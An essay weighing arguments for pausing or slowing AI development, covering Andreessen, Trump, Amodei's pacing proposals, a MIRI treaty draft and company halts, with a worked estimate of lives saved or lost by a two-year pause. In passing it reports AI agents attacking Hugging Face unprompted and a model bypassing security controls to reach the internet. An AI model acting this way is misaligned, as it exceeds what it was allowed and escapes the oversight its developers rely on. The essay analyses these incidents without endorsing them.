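In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths that AI would have prevented a form of murder. The loss he describes is finite and has a plausible mechanism. If better AI leads to better medicine, some people will die because it was delayed. But he doesn't estimate how many, and "any deceleration" covers a week spent on a security check as well as a permanent ban. He also leaves out the people a slowdown might save. For example, Frances Kelsey protected many American children from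 death or severe birth defects by holding up the approval of thalidomide.

A more recent essay, Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds*, does put a number on the loss. It claims that giving up superintelligence risks as much devastation as building it, and that the death toll "could quickly top a billion". About 62 million people die each year, so a superintelligence that prevented every death would take about sixteen years to save a billion people.

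Even if we accept the figure of one billion, the comparison doesn't support the author's conclusion. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill eight billion people, so on these figures building it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below one in eight. The author gives no probability, but thinks that efforts to control such a system may be futile and that it may eventually "destroy us all".

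The author's best reply is that the benefits would come long before the disaster, so many people would live out longer lives before it happened. But the early benefits in the essay come from systems far short of superintelligence, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and a Microsoft program that diagnoses disease. The author argues that any ban on progress towards superintelligence would stunt these systems too. That may be partly true, but it is the claim that most needs evidence, because the estimate of a billion deaths depends on it.

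Someone who opposes even a short pause on these grounds has to explain why the pause would not end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI is advancing quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and that once they lose confidence it will be hard to win them back. On this view, a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress, and might mean that nobody ever built superintelligence.

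This is a reasonable worry, but wolajacy also expects computing to keep getting cheaper during the slump. A later generation could then do the same work with less money, which suggests that development would be delayed for a long time rather than abandoned.

### If China does not stop

President Donald Trump's main reason for refusing to slow AI is that China would gain. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that he told reporters in September 2026 that whoever wins with AI wins. Two weeks later he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he compared the fear of AI to the fear of global warming, from which "you're all supposed to be dead now". No mainstream climate forecast predicted that everyone would be dead by 2026, and even if one had, its failure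 would be very little evidence about AI.

The argument about China is much better, especially against a halt that binds only American companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want a worldwide halt, yet in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere.

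Trump also said that America was "leading China by a lot". A large lead is a poor reason for refusing to discuss a joint halt. If America is that far ahead, it could pause for longer without being overtaken than if the two were level. As Rabi told Eisenhower, the leader also gains most when both sides stop. However, checking that the other side has stopped is probably harder with AI than with nuclear tests.

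A government can also lengthen its lead without racing. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* describes it as an attempt to stop China using advanced American chips from abroad. If such controls work, they make a pause safer. On the day that report appeared, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he would not allow anyone to "control or stifle" superintelligence. He called it "almost completely good", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

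Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the argument about rivals more carefully in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". By writing "or", he avoids counting both losses in full, which would be a mistake because a rival that built AI would also produce most of its benefits, though perhaps not for everyone.

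In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that only the first reason depends on China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would still refuse, his remaining reasons are the benefits and his confidence that people can build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of that confidence in the essay.

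### Six months, ten years or no fixed end

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for "at least 6 months". Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview about a new proposal, mentions the letter. The signatories wanted governments to intervene if the laboratories refused, but they gave no probability of disaster. The laboratories continued, and no government imposed a moratorium.

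Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The signatories of that year's open letter did propose writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, but Amodei's objection is about research. He thinks the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

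Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". If extinction is that likely, hardly any benefit could outweigh the risk. A reader who puts the chance at 10 per cent would need a different argument to support the indefinite worldwide halt they call for.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote their draft treaty with such readers in mind. They say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and that even this is unacceptable. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work on superintelligence until people can build it safely, which could take decades.

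The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. This limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would check how people used larger collections of chips, and the coalition would also restrict research into better training methods. People could keep using existing AI.

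The treaty is meant to bind every country, so it deals with the argument about rivals better than any other proposal here. Scher and colleagues admit that it has drawbacks, including the loss of some beneficial AI and of the American lead, but judge that racing towards superintelligence carries even greater risks. Their comparison is brief, though, and they do not quantify the lost benefits. They note that governments take strict precautions in the nuclear industry against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. But governments can be strict about reactors partly because other power stations can supply the electricity.

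For people alive now, the comparison depends on how long the halt lasts. Removing a 10 per cent chance of extinction would save 800 million lives on average. If superintelligence would otherwise have prevented every death, a halt of about thirteen years would lead to that many deaths. If it would have prevented only one death in ten, the halt could last about 130 years before it led to as many deaths as it prevented. A halt of "potentially decades" could therefore be far too long or easily worthwhile, depending on what superintelligence could do for medicine.

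Counting future generations changes the answer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors have replied to arguments for speed by saying that the stakes are cosmic in scale and therefore favour delay. Bostrom reached the same conclusion in 2003. Both arguments have the same weakness, because anyone who relies on the astronomical numbers alone could defend a long halt even if it reduced risk by an amount too small to measure.

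In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years, enforced through hardware, as a middle course between the letter and the treaty. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained it in the Nautilus interview. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. People would keep the benefits of today's AI, and rivals would find it harder to cheat once the old chips wore out. Until then, someone would have to track the training chips that companies already own.

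In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The article also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. A risk of that size could easily justify a pause of a year or two. To justify a permanent ban, Ansari would also need to argue that people will never learn to build superintelligence safely, or that its benefits are smaller than its supporters believe.

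### From stopping to slowing

By the second half of 2026, many people who worried about AI wanted to slow its development rather than stop it. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then democratic countries to coordinate on limits, and finally authoritarian governments to join an agreement to the extent that it could be verified.

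Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and he thought this could outpace people's ability to control them. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This argument is much more ordinary than most of those on either side, because it concerns a finite loss within a stated period and is based on an accident that had already happened.

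He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, though he doesn't say by how much. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wants companies to spend the time on better day-to-day safeguards, alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), understanding what happens inside models, and testing.

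The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the same question when Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause that September. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel replied, "Pause to do what?" and argued that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely. That could happen if, for example, companies kept buying chips during the pause and then trained a far more powerful model as soon as it ended.

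The case for a pause also depends on its timing. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, the blogger natezsharpe supports restraint, but when he wrote it, he thought an immediate pause was neither feasible nor quite warranted. Drawing on the researcher Carl Shulman, he argues that a pause achieves more the closer developers are to human-level AI, and that a pause that achieved nothing would make people less willing to try again. But a late pause has to stop an industry with more momentum, and a single cheater might need only a short time to finish building human-level AI. The blogger suggests agreeing in advance on the warning signs that would trigger a global halt.

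Amodei's checkpoints work similarly. A developer whose model reached a certain level of ability would have to show that it was safe before going further. If no developer could show this, all of them would have to stop. His plan therefore contains a conditional moratorium, even though he rejects a pause. The main difference is that the treaty from Scher and colleagues would stop developers until they could prove safety, while Amodei would let them continue until they reached a checkpoint.

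To pace AI development, Amodei proposes a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He had already compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe option is to stop the car.

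Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level once it was improving itself. Under the voluntary version, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, much too short for the "extra year or two" that Amodei asked for. Six waits of 60 to 90 days under the legal version add up to 12 to 18 months, which is close to what he asked for and might be long enough. Both totals are generous estimates of the delay, because developers could keep using older models to build the next one while they waited.

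### What the companies halted

Both leading American companies stopped some of their own work in 2026. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission. At the end of that month, OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers raised safety concerns.

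Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He expected it to last at least six weeks and said he might extend it. The company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and planned to add more than a hundred others. It continued to sell its existing models.

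On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Unlike a speed limit, which postpones benefits, a cap on capability gives some of them up for as long as it stays in place. Lotz describes the limits as evolving, so Altman and Brockman may mean to raise the cap over time.

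We can learn little from these halts about whether a longer pause would be worthwhile. When one company waits six weeks, its competitors keep going, so the world loses almost none of the benefits and avoids little of the risk. The halts are evidence against the claim that no company can risk slowing down, since both companies went ahead with them while acknowledging that it hurt them competitively. Still, Anthropic could withstand the setback unusually easily. It had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record less than two weeks before its announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

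| Statement | What happens otherwise | Probability given | How long, and who stops | How it stands up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | AI prevents deaths sooner | None | Any slowdown by anyone | Finite stake; ignores lives that delay could save |
| Quillette | AI saves over a billion people | None | For good; everyone | States the stake; its figures favour building only below a one-in-eight risk |
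| wolajacy | Investment carries AI through | A "moderate" risk | Any pause that scares investors | Explains how a pause could become permanent; cheaper computing weakens the explanation |
| Trump, 2026 | America keeps its lead | None | Any slowdown; the United States | Strong against a halt by one country; doesn't address a joint one |
| Open letter, 2023 | Laboratories race on | None | At least six months; all laboratories | Clear about length; nobody enforced it |
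| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Extinction | Close to certainty | No fixed end; everyone | Not Pascalian; needs a very high probability |
| Scher and colleagues | A serious risk of extinction | Around 10% | Potentially decades; all countries | Deals with rivals; weighs the benefits lost only briefly |
| Amodei | AI outruns efforts to control it | None | An extra year or two; democracies first | Says what the time is for; doesn't say how far the risk would fall |

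### A two-year pause, worked through

Suppose every frontier developer in the United States and China stopped training more capable models for two years. People would keep using existing models, and safety research would continue. The inputs below are illustrative, and the calculation counts only the eight billion people alive now.

| Illustrative input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths over two years that better AI would have prevented | 1% (1 million) | 10% (12 million) | 100% (124 million) |
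| Fall in the chance of extinction if the pause holds | 0.1 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| Chance of leakage, meaning that a rival keeps training and takes the lead | 10% | 30% | 60% |

If the pause leaks, assume that it removes no risk and that the rival's carelessness adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction. One point is worth 80 million lives on average. With the middle estimates, in millions of lives:

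Risk removed if the pause holds = 0.7 × 80 = 56

Risk added if it leaks = 0.3 × 80 = 24

Lives saved by pausing = 56 − 24 − 12 = 20

So the pause saves 20 million lives on average. In the next table, one input changes at a time while the other two stay at their middle values.

| Input changed | Result at the low estimate | Result at the high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits lost | 31 million saved | 92 million lost |
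| Risk removed | 30 million lost | 244 million saved |
| Chance of leakage | 52 million saved | 28 million lost |

Changing any of the three inputs can change whether a pause saves lives, but the amount of risk it removes matters most. Using a low, middle and high estimate for each input gives 27 combinations. If the pause removes only 0.1 percentage points of risk, it causes more deaths than it prevents in all nine combinations of the other two inputs. If it removes five points, it saves lives in eight of the nine. If it removes one point, it saves lives in four of the nine, depending on the benefits and the leakage.

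The risk a pause would remove depends on how dangerous AI is and what fraction of the danger two years of work could eliminate. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, removing half of it gives the high estimate, a tenth gives the middle one and a hundredth gives the low one. Two people who agree that the risk is 10 per cent can therefore still disagree about the pause. Public argument is mostly about the chance of extinction, but Patel asks what fraction of it a pause would remove, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

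If only the United States pauses, the likelihood of leakage decides whether the pause saves lives. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which would leave it eighteen months of a two-year pause to move ahead. If that made leakage 90 per cent likely, the pause would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it cut the risk by five percentage points whenever it held. If the pause bound both countries, Scher and colleagues think anyone else would need about two years to catch up, so the middle estimate of 30 per cent may be reasonable for a two-year pause but would be too low for a ten-year one.

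The calculation can also allow for wolajacy's fear of an AI winter. If investors took another ten years to return, the middle estimate of the benefits lost would rise from 12 million lives to 72 million. On average, the pause would then lead to a net loss of 40 million lives instead of a net saving of 20 million. Anyone planning a two-year pause would need a way to keep researchers employed and chip factories open until it ended.

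This argument isn't Pascalian at the middle estimates. If both the risk removed and the risk added by a leak were a thousand times smaller, the pause would save about 30,000 lives and lose 12 million. Counting future generations would make the 12 million almost irrelevant, but it wouldn't justify every pause. At the low estimate of risk removed, even a 10 per cent chance of leakage adds slightly more risk than the pause removes, so someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival should oppose the pause too.
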